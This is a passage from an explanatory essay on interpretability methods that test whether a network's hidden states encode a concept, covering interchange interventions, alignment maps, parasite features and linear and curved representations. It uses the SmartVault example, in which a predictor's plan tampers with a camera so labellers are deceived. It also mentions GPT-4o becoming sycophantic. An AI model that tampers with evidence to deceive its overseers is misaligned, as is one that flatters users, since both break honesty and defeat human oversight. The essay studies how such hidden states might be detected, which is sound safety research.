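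The prediction for a swap depends on the variable's value in the source and on whether the visitor in the base has a pass. If *D* and *S* have the same value on every tested input, copying either one from the source gives the same prediction. The IIA is therefore exactly the same for both descriptions, whatever the alignment map, the layer or the number of swaps. A score of 100% would show that the network uses this state to decide about the door, but not whether the state means "the diamond is there" or "the screen shows a diamond".

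The table lists the possible kinds of source when the visitor in the base has a pass.

| Source input | *D* | *S* | Door if the state means *D* | Door if the state means *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place and on the screen | true | true | open | open |
| Diamond gone, screen shows an empty stand | false | false | closed | closed |
| Diamond gone, screen shows old footage | false | true | closed | open |
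| Diamond in place, camera covered | true | false | open | closed |

Only sources from the last two rows separate the descriptions. The base can be any input in which the visitor has a pass, since without a pass the door stays closed either way. Each input has a value for *D*, for *S* and for the pass, which makes eight kinds of input and 64 kinds of ordered pair. Of these, 16 separate the two descriptions:

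- The base is any of the four kinds with a pass, and the source shows old footage of a stolen diamond, with or without a pass (8 pairs).
- The base is any of the four kinds with a pass, and the source has a covered camera and the diamond in place, with or without a pass (8 pairs).

Ordinary runs on inputs from the last two rows would also separate the descriptions, if the visitor has a pass.

These inputs are hard to label correctly. Anyone can read *S* off the screen, but a person who judges *D* from the screen will get the third row wrong, because the old footage is meant to deceive them. They will record the diamond as present and predict that the door opens. If the hidden state stands for *D*, the network will keep the door closed and the swap will count as a failure. Adding these inputs with wrong labels therefore makes the test favour *S* over the correct description.

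The covered-camera case is easier to test. Researchers can put the diamond in the vault themselves, cover the camera and label the input correctly. They can also stage a theft by removing the diamond and playing old footage. These tests could show that the state doesn't simply depend on what the screen shows.

But they leave a third candidate, *B*, which is "a person with the evidence available to the labellers would believe that the diamond is there". The labels match *B* by definition, so the test can't separate *B* from *D* where the labels are right, and it favours *B* where they are wrong. This is how the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator appears in an interchange experiment. Staged thefts help only with tampering that people can devise and recognise, but the worry is about tampering that they can't.

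### Crediting the wrong input

A known puzzle for causal abstraction has the same structure with only two inputs. A network has inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. A middle node copies *x*₁, the output copies the middle node, and *x*₂ has no effect on the output. Only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur.

Suppose a high-level model has a first variable that sets a second, which sets the output. We align the first variable with *x*₂, the second with the middle node, and the model's output with the network's output. The two models agree on (0,0) and (1,1) because *x*₂ equals *x*₁ on both inputs. They also agree when we set the middle node directly, because the output follows it in both. The high-level model therefore passes, even though it attributes an effect of *x*₁ to *x*₂. On the input (1,0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

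The swaps check the middle node's effects. Their only check on whether the right input feeds that node is the values it takes on the tested inputs, and on those inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are interchangeable.

Adding an explicit condition that the inputs are always equal makes the high-level model's predictions correct, but it doesn't make *x*₂ the cause of the output. An account of the mechanism should identify the right cause even on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). No finite set of tests can remove this problem in general, because for any tested range one can construct a second network that behaves identically within it and differently outside it.

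In the puzzle, trying the input (1,0) settles the question. In the vault, *D* corresponds to *x*₁ and *S* to *x*₂, and the old footage of a stolen diamond corresponds to (0,1). Researchers can run the network on that input too, but they can't tell which description the result supports unless they know the diamond is gone.

### Who supplies the high-level model

Every test described so far requires a person to specify the variables first. Human concepts may be a good place to start. Goyal and Bengio, whom Millière and Buckner cite, speculate that causally important variables tend to correspond to words in natural language. But the words a person first chooses can be wrong, even for a simple board game.

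Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They used non-linear probes to find a representation of each square as black, white or empty. Changing the network's hidden states to match an altered board changed its predicted moves accordingly. They concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead probed for whether each square belongs to the player about to move, to the opponent or to nobody. Linear probes for these variables were highly accurate, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to change the predicted moves.

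The choice of variables matters because "mine" and "theirs" switch colours every turn. A square is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. If *m* is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and *t* is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, the square is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates black squares from white ones, so even a network that encodes both variables linearly can appear to have no linear representation of "black".

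A researcher who insisted on the original variables could have wrongly concluded from linear maps that the network doesn't represent the board, or from flexible maps that it represents colours in a complicated way. With better variables, the representation no longer looked complicated.

A network may also draw finer distinctions than people do. Suppose the vault network distinguishes a diamond on its stand from one left on the vault floor, and opens the door only in the first case. The human variable *D* is true in both. If the diamond is on the floor in 10% of inputs and every visitor has a pass, then swapping in the state from one of those inputs will close the door where the human model predicts that it opens. Assuming that all other swaps work, the IIA is 90%. The errors all come from one distinction that the high-level model lacks, although the score alone could be mistaken for a good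 match with some noise. Adding a third value to the variable would raise the IIA to 100%.

The network's state can also be coarser than the human concept. If the network never distinguishes a real diamond from a glass replica, no finer high-level model will make its state mean "the real diamond is there". People can overlook this when the tests include no replicas.

### What a failed test shows

A network can fail the test because researchers chose the wrong variables, as in the Othello case, or the wrong layer or class of maps. Defenders of a hypothesis can therefore always suggest that the concept is present and the test missed it.

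Psychologists and linguists make this kind of argument when they distinguish competence from performance. A speaker who knows the grammar of a language may still make mistakes because of limited memory, so mistakes alone don't prove ignorance. Millière and Buckner argue that the distinction can apply to language models too, but that anyone who blames a failure on an outside limitation needs independent evidence for that limitation. Otherwise, people could defend any hypothesis this way. In the Othello case, the evidence was that researchers used new variables to correctly predict the effects of interventions. The claim that a network uses an undiscovered non-linear code has no such support until someone finds the code and tests it.

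A failure is also stronger evidence that a concept is absent if the method can normally find the concept when it is present. If the same kind of map succeeds on networks that researchers built by hand to contain the concept, in a similar form and at a similar size, its failure on a new network is moderately good evidence that the new network lacks the concept in that form.

If two situations give a network identical inputs, its hidden states are identical too, so no map from those states can recover the difference between the situations. For example, no map can detect a theft if the network receives exactly what it would have received without the theft. The predictor in the SmartVault story also receives the plan of action, so its inputs differ between a plan that includes tampering with the camera and one that doesn't.

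## Which restrictions on the map can be defended

When a concept reaches the hidden state, whether researchers find it depends on how much freedom they give the alignment map. A good restriction excludes false matches and keeps real ones. It also needs a justification independent of the scores, or researchers could pick whichever restriction gives the result they hoped for. Most proposals limit the form of the map, from single neurons up to non-linear maps of limited size. Others add tests that a match must pass, whatever the map's form.

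### Single neurons

The strictest proposal keeps the neurons as they are and only sorts them into groups. It is based on the privileged bases hypothesis, according to which individual neurons carry the concepts. Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for this hypothesis as indirect. Some neurons have activations far outside the usual range, for example, and Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information.

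Parasite features are hard to produce by swapping whole neurons, because each neuron can only take a value it had on a real input. A difference in one neuron can't become a change in another, as it did with the inert gender neuron. A false match is still possible if two signals cancel. Suppose two neurons both record the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and the next layer adds the first to its verb-number signal and subtracts the second. The two cancel in ordinary runs, so gender has no effect on the verb. But swapping only the first neuron from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 2 to the signal. A signal of −1, for singular, becomes +1, and the network writes "are". Makelov and colleagues argued that strong signals rarely cancel this exactly in trained networks, so such cases may be uncommon.

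The restriction misses real features. The "and" network has no neuron for "P is true", and in the trained equality network no block of neighbouring neurons scored nearly as high as a rotation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for rotations and other linear maps rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store concepts along directions. Its popularity probably owes much to an early finding that, in word embeddings, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same vector as the step from "woman" to "man", as if the embeddings had a direction for gender. How often such analogies work depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the GloVe embeddings solved 75% of them on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

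Researchers have since reported linear representations of many concepts in language models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some of them linearly. Several counterexamples contradict the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, and finding a linear representation of one concept is little evidence that another concept has one. For instance, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in two language models for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

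A third version, by Park and colleagues, is closest to what an interchange experiment assumes. In this version, pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen", should all differ along a shared subspace. A linear probe should be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector should change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable definition of length and angle unifies these three properties. However, their proof covers only the last layer before the output, and most DAS experiments on language models intervene in earlier layers.

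Citing the linear representation hypothesis in general is therefore not enough to justify a linear map. Lee and colleagues conclude that a linearity claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and set of inputs. In Othello-GPT, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at predicting a piece's colour, but 99% at the fourth of seven layers when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

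A successful linear probe is weak evidence of a linear representation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, a linear probe can almost always recover the quantities behind the data from a large enough set of random non-linear features. In a simulation, they passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. Once the probed layer had about 100 neurons, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

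The two networks differed when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction and predicted the hidden state from the two numbers. In the untrained network, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the hidden state. They explained 99% in a network trained to output them with a penalty on large weights, and 78% in one trained without the penalty. The hidden states of the network trained with the penalty lay on a plane, while those of the untrained network lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

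A parasite feature needs a direction that separates inputs by the concept. The experiments on real networks concern vision models, but the proof implies more generally that such a direction should exist in a wide layer for a broad range of concepts, even if the network learned nothing about them.

### Curved representations

Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, represent the position of a token by rings around a common centre. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models place the numbers in two-digit addition problems on a spiral.

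A linear map can still capture the circles, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation lets a researcher swap the whole plane at once. Engels and colleagues claim in their title only that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". Suppose Monday sits at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow in equal steps of about 51 degrees, so Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). Copying both coordinates from a Thursday input into a Monday input gives exactly Thursday. Copying only the horizontal coordinate gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday. A researcher who allowed only one coordinate might wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of the day.

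Rings are harder for a linear map to handle. Suppose a point's distance from the centre is 1 when one concept is false and 2 when it is true, and its angle represents a second concept. Changing only the first concept means moving the point inwards or outwards at a fixed angle. A linear swap moves the point by an amount that depends on a weighted sum of the source's coordinates. That sum varies around the ring, so the result depends on the source's angle as well as its distance. Swapping the whole plane would copy the correct distance, but it would also copy the angle. A non-linear map that converts the plane to distance and angle separates the two concepts.

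Curved representations are probably common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that varied mainly in one gradual quantity, such as an age, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the layer 19 hidden states along the main directions in which they varied. The states formed smooth curves and surfaces, on which neighbouring points had similar meanings. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving the hidden state gradually between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model uses this structure.

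Bhalla and colleagues analyse these shapes with a model in which a hidden state is the sum of a few points, each on its own curved surface. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every surface is a straight ray. They don't claim that real networks satisfy this model, but if it holds, each surface lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and a linear map can isolate a concept whose subspace doesn't overlap with the others. Some subspaces must overlap when their dimensions add up to more than the layer has.

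*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving a hidden state between two values. Moving it along the curve gave outputs close to the model's ordinary behaviour, while moving it in a straight line passed through states off the curve and gave unnatural outputs. When the researchers instead searched for changes to the hidden state that would give a natural sequence of outputs, they recovered the curve. Swapping the whole subspace avoids the straight-line problem because it jumps from one point on the curve to another.

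### Rotations and other linear maps

Flat subspaces leave a choice between rotations and invertible linear maps. The two differ less in form than in what a swap can do with them. If *n* is the size of the hidden state and *k* the number of swapped coordinates, a swap with either kind of map has the form

**b**′ = **b** + *P*(**s** − **b**),

where the matrix *P* picks out the part of the difference between source and base that the swap transfers. With a rotation, *P* depends only on which subspace the researchers swap, and choosing one takes *k*(*n* − *k*) numbers. With an invertible linear map, the swap can read one subspace and move the state along another, which doubles the count to 2*k*(*n* − *k*).

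Swapping a single coordinate in Alpaca's hidden state of 4,096 numbers leaves 4,095 numbers to choose for a rotation and 8,190 for a linear map. Swapping 10% of the coordinates, the upper end of what Boundless DAS used, leaves about 1.5 million and 3 million. The number of coordinates therefore affects the freedom of the map far more than the choice between rotations and linear maps. A report that a concept fits "under a rotation" means much more if the swap used one coordinate than if it used 400.

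The map that linked gender to verb number was a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. When the swap replaces a single coordinate, this map has all the freedom of an invertible linear map. The direction the swap reads and the direction it moves along always lie in a common plane, and the rotation can bring any plane into the first two coordinates.

Real concepts may need a general linear map rather than a rotation if their directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose a layer stores *p* along (1, 0) and *q* along (1, 1), so the hidden state is (*p* + *q*, *q*). Later layers can recover *p* as *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *q* as *h*₂. A linear map can swap *p* alone by reading along (1, −1) and moving along (1, 0). A rotation has to read and move along the same line. If it uses the line through (1, −1), then raising *p* from 0 to 1 changes the state by (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers *q*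 by 0.5. On any other line, differences in *q* between the two inputs would affect the swap.

Rotations limit parasite features because they can't amplify the difference between two inputs as a linear map can. But they still allow some false matches. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did about as well as linear maps on the absurd gender rule.

### Non-linear maps of limited size and the debate over probes

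If some real concepts are curved, researchers may want to allow non-linear maps but limit their size. Sutter and colleagues point out that probe researchers had already debated how powerful a probe may be. That debate produced several remedies, but Sutter and colleagues consider it unresolved.

A probe can score well just by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. As one remedy, Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task, which assigns a random label to each word type. The gap between the scores on real and random labels, called selectivity, measures how much of the success comes from the representation.

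For alignment maps, the equivalent of a control task is an arbitrary high-level model. The experiment in which a carry adds 1, 2 or 3 instead of 10 is one such control. The map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every wrong amount, so its selectivity for the right amount can't exceed 3.4 percentage points. This control takes little compute and doesn't require a second network. It is also stricter than a random rotation, because it measures how well a full search can do on an implausible hypothesis.

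A second remedy was to report accuracy for a range of probe sizes instead of one. In the Pythia experiments, such a curve would show that smaller and smaller maps fit the algorithm as training proceeds, which a single score from an eight-layer map would not show. The curve can be used to compare networks, but it doesn't establish how small a map must be for its match to count.

Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length instead, which is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits that describe the probe. Applied to alignment maps, this would penalise maps that store answers. With 1,000 inputs and one variable, a map of the kind used in Sutter and colleagues' proof has to store answers for 999,000 pairs, which takes about a million bits if the answers are yes or no. A linear map that swaps one coordinate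 of a 4,096-dimensional state needs 8,190 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. But description length can't separate a faithful linear map from a parasitic one, because both descriptions are the same length. A non-linear map that computes the algorithm by a short rule could also have a short description.

Some researchers rejected limits altogether. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that to measure how much information a representation contains, one should use the best probe available, however complex. This is sensible for measuring information, but it doesn't help decide which algorithm a network runs. If different inputs always give different hidden states, the hidden state contains all the information in the input, so an unlimited probe finds every concept that the input determines.

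In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues proposed a more useful limit. To find out what a part of the network could extract from its input, they required the probe to have the same form as that part. For example, a probe of what an attention head could read should itself be an attention head. This justifies a particular size of map based on the network rather than the researcher's preferences.

Applied to an alignment map, the rule would allow only variables that the next layer could read. It would exclude a ten-layer map that recovers an equality through steps the next layer can't carry out. It would exclude little in a transformer, because each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons and can compute many things. The rule also considers only whether the next layer could read a variable. The next layer could easily read a subject's gender, so the rule would not exclude the false match between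 gender and verb number.

Researchers can also restrict the information used to fit the map. DAS adjusts its map to produce the answers that the high-level model predicts, which favors maps that compute those answers themselves. Fitting a curve only to the positions of the hidden states avoids this problem, so a later match with a high-level model is better evidence that the network contains the concept. However, methods without labels may not separate the concept a researcher cares about. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to break one curved surface into many overlapping fragments.

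### Which changes of coordinates preserve an abstraction

Part of the freedom in choosing a map is harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify exactly which part, given a constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They re-express the coordinates with an invertible function, translate the interventions to match, and ask whether each concept can still be computed from a single block and whether each intervention still sets a block to a fixed value.

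They prove that this holds for every abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if the function combines an invertible change of coordinates within each block with a reordering of coordinates that moves the concept labels along with them.

The equality task shows what goes wrong when a function mixes blocks. Let *e*₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and *e*₂ be 1 if the second pair matches, each in its own block. Replace them with

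*y*₁ = *e*₁ XOR *e*₂ and *y*₂ = *e*₂.

The new coordinate *y*₁ is 1 when exactly one pair matches, which is when the answer is "false". No information is lost, since *e*₁ is *y*₁ XOR *y*₂. But "first pair equal" now depends on both blocks. Setting *e*₁ to 0 means copying the current value of *y*₂ into *y*₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The circuit of Geiger, Harding and Icard had almost the same form, with one node for an equality and one for the final answer.

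For alignment maps, the theorem suggests restricting how the map divides the hidden state between concepts. The coordinates it uses inside a block don't matter. For the days of the week, one can describe the plane by horizontal and vertical position or by angle and distance, as long as a swap replaces the whole plane. Similarly, two DAS runs that learn very different rotations may have found the same subspace. A complexity measure that counts every parameter of the map would penalise differences that have no effect on the swaps.

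The theorem's guarantee covers all abstractions on the given blocks, so a function that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are given and exact. If the original match is a parasite feature, the permitted changes preserve it as well as they would a faithful one. If the only requirement is that predictions still agree, and the blocks need not be separate, every invertible function passes, provided the interventions are also translated.

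In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts. Only four of the ten reproduced the data accurately enough to keep. Zaghw and colleagues changed a concept in the reference by editing its block, then translated the edit into the other four. The results matched the intended change with a normalised error of at most 0.012, close to the error of about 0.008 without any edit. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but it does not show that blocks in language models behave the same way, because the networks' architecture suited the data.

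### Tests that apply to any map

The most common additional test is to try the map on new inputs. This rules out maps that store answers, such as the one that failed on new names in an untrained Pythia model. It doesn't rule out parasite features, since the map for the carry worked on new problems and the map for sentiment worked on new words. The test also became weaker as layers widened in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, where probes on random features extrapolated poorly to new conditions in narrow layers but nearly as well as probes on trained features in very wide ones. New inputs are most informative when they separate the concept from a rival, as covering the camera separates the diamond from the screen.

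The test can also reject a real concept that the network uses only in familiar contexts. The classifier of Li and colleagues helps by predicting in advance which new inputs a partial match should cover.

Requiring the method to fail on untrained networks would be too strict, since random layers already carry many real concepts. A clear gap between the scores of trained and untrained networks is a better standard. It still may not exclude parasite features, because training could create the clean groups and steering directions they need.

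Another proposal is to keep swapped states close to states the network naturally produces. For a curved concept, this favours swapping the whole subspace, as with Thursday above. Researchers use swaps partly to create combinations that ordinary inputs don't, so a strict version of this rule would forbid some of the most informative tests. A lenient version would admit parasite features whose swaps lead to states the network produces for other inputs.

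Deleting the supposed representation tests whether the network needs it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an early version by Elazar and colleagues, who found a concept's direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured the change in the model's performance. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane that supposedly represented the carry in Llama, the model's addition accuracy barely changed, which was good evidence against the match.

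A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because the deleted part may contain something else the model needs. For example, the parasitic sentiment map moved the hidden state along a direction that changes the predicted sentiment. If the model normally uses that direction, deleting it would make the model worse at judging sentiment, even though the map's link to entertainment and food is false. An unchanged score is also ambiguous if the network has a backup, as in the small network where *A* and *B* both copy the input.

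The most direct test for parasite features is to check whether the direction that separates inputs agrees with the direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues did this with plots, but one can also compare how far the swap moves the hidden state along the steering direction with how far apart real inputs with those two values of the concept lie along it. For a faithful match, the two distances should be similar. In the gender example, the swap moves the state by 2, while sentences about men and women don't differ along the number direction at all.

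This comparison needs care when a concept's effect depends on other variables. In the equality task, making the first pair match changes the answer to "true" if the second pair matches and to "false" if it doesn't, so no single steering direction works for all inputs. Researchers would have to make the comparison separately for inputs where the second pair matches and inputs where it doesn't. For a concept represented along a curve, they would check whether the outputs change in the natural order as the state moves along the curve.

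### Usefulness as a defence

Some researchers would judge methods by what they help people do. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of DAS, answers critics of the whole field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), though he doesn't discuss alignment maps. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. He recommends assessing interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the field, and looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. He lists causal abstraction's improvements to steering language models from the inside among the successes so far.

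For alignment maps, this suggests keeping a restriction if the matches it allows help people improve or control models. But swapping a parasite feature also gives reliable control over the output, so successful steering can't show that the network uses the concept. Improvements that last in situations where a false match should fail would be better evidence.

Potts concedes that he has no success story for AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals played a part. To assess a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. That is a reason to continue the research and follow his recommendations about theory, but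 it doesn't favour one class of maps over another.

### Comparing the restrictions

The table sets each restriction against two known kinds of false match and lists the real features it would miss.

| Restriction | A map that computes the algorithm itself | Parasite features | Real features it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons only | excludes | excludes, unless signals cancel | concepts spread over several neurons |
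| Rotations | mostly excludes, but scores on large random networks can exceed chance | admits some | concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular, and some curved ones |
| Invertible linear maps | mostly excludes | admits many | concepts that share a subspace, such as rings |
| Non-linear maps of limited size | depends on the limit | admits | concepts that need a larger map |
| Works on new inputs | excludes stored answers, admits rules | admits | concepts used only in familiar contexts |
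| Scores higher than on untrained networks | excludes, if the map does equally well there | admits some | concepts that random layers already carry |
| Swapped states resemble natural ones | admits | excludes some, if compared with inputs that have the same values | concepts whose swaps create unusual combinations |
| Deletion harms performance | admits | excludes some | concepts with a backup copy |
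| Separating and steering directions agree | applies mainly to linear maps | excludes | concepts whose effect depends on other variables, unless these are held fixed |

If two concepts have the same value on every tested input, as with the diamond and the screen, no restriction on the form of the map can separate them.

The best-supported combination is a rotation that swaps few coordinates, with these checks:

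- The match holds on new inputs, including some that separate the concept from its likely rivals.
- The score is well above what the same search reaches on untrained networks and on arbitrary high-level models.
- Real inputs with different values of the concept differ along the steering direction by about as much as the swap moves the state.

Deletion provides useful additional evidence, but it shouldn't be a requirement because a network may have backups for the deleted part. The case for this combination is that rotations with few coordinates leave little room for the map itself to compute the algorithm, and the checks target the false matches that rotations still allow. The combination needs testing on networks whose algorithm researchers already know, such as the hand-built equality network.

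Restricting the map to be linear assumes that, at the chosen layer, the concept occupies a flat subspace roughly perpendicular to those of the other concepts, and that later layers read it from there. The evidence for this varies between concepts, models and layers, so researchers have to argue for it in each case. Sutter and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise see no alternative to weighing accuracy against complexity. If the states are visibly curved, the most defensible extension is to swap the whole flat subspace that contains the curve. If another concept shares that subspace, the swap would change that concept too. A non-linear map could then be fitted to the shape of the states without using the high-level model's answers, so that it at least does not learn the match it is supposed to test.
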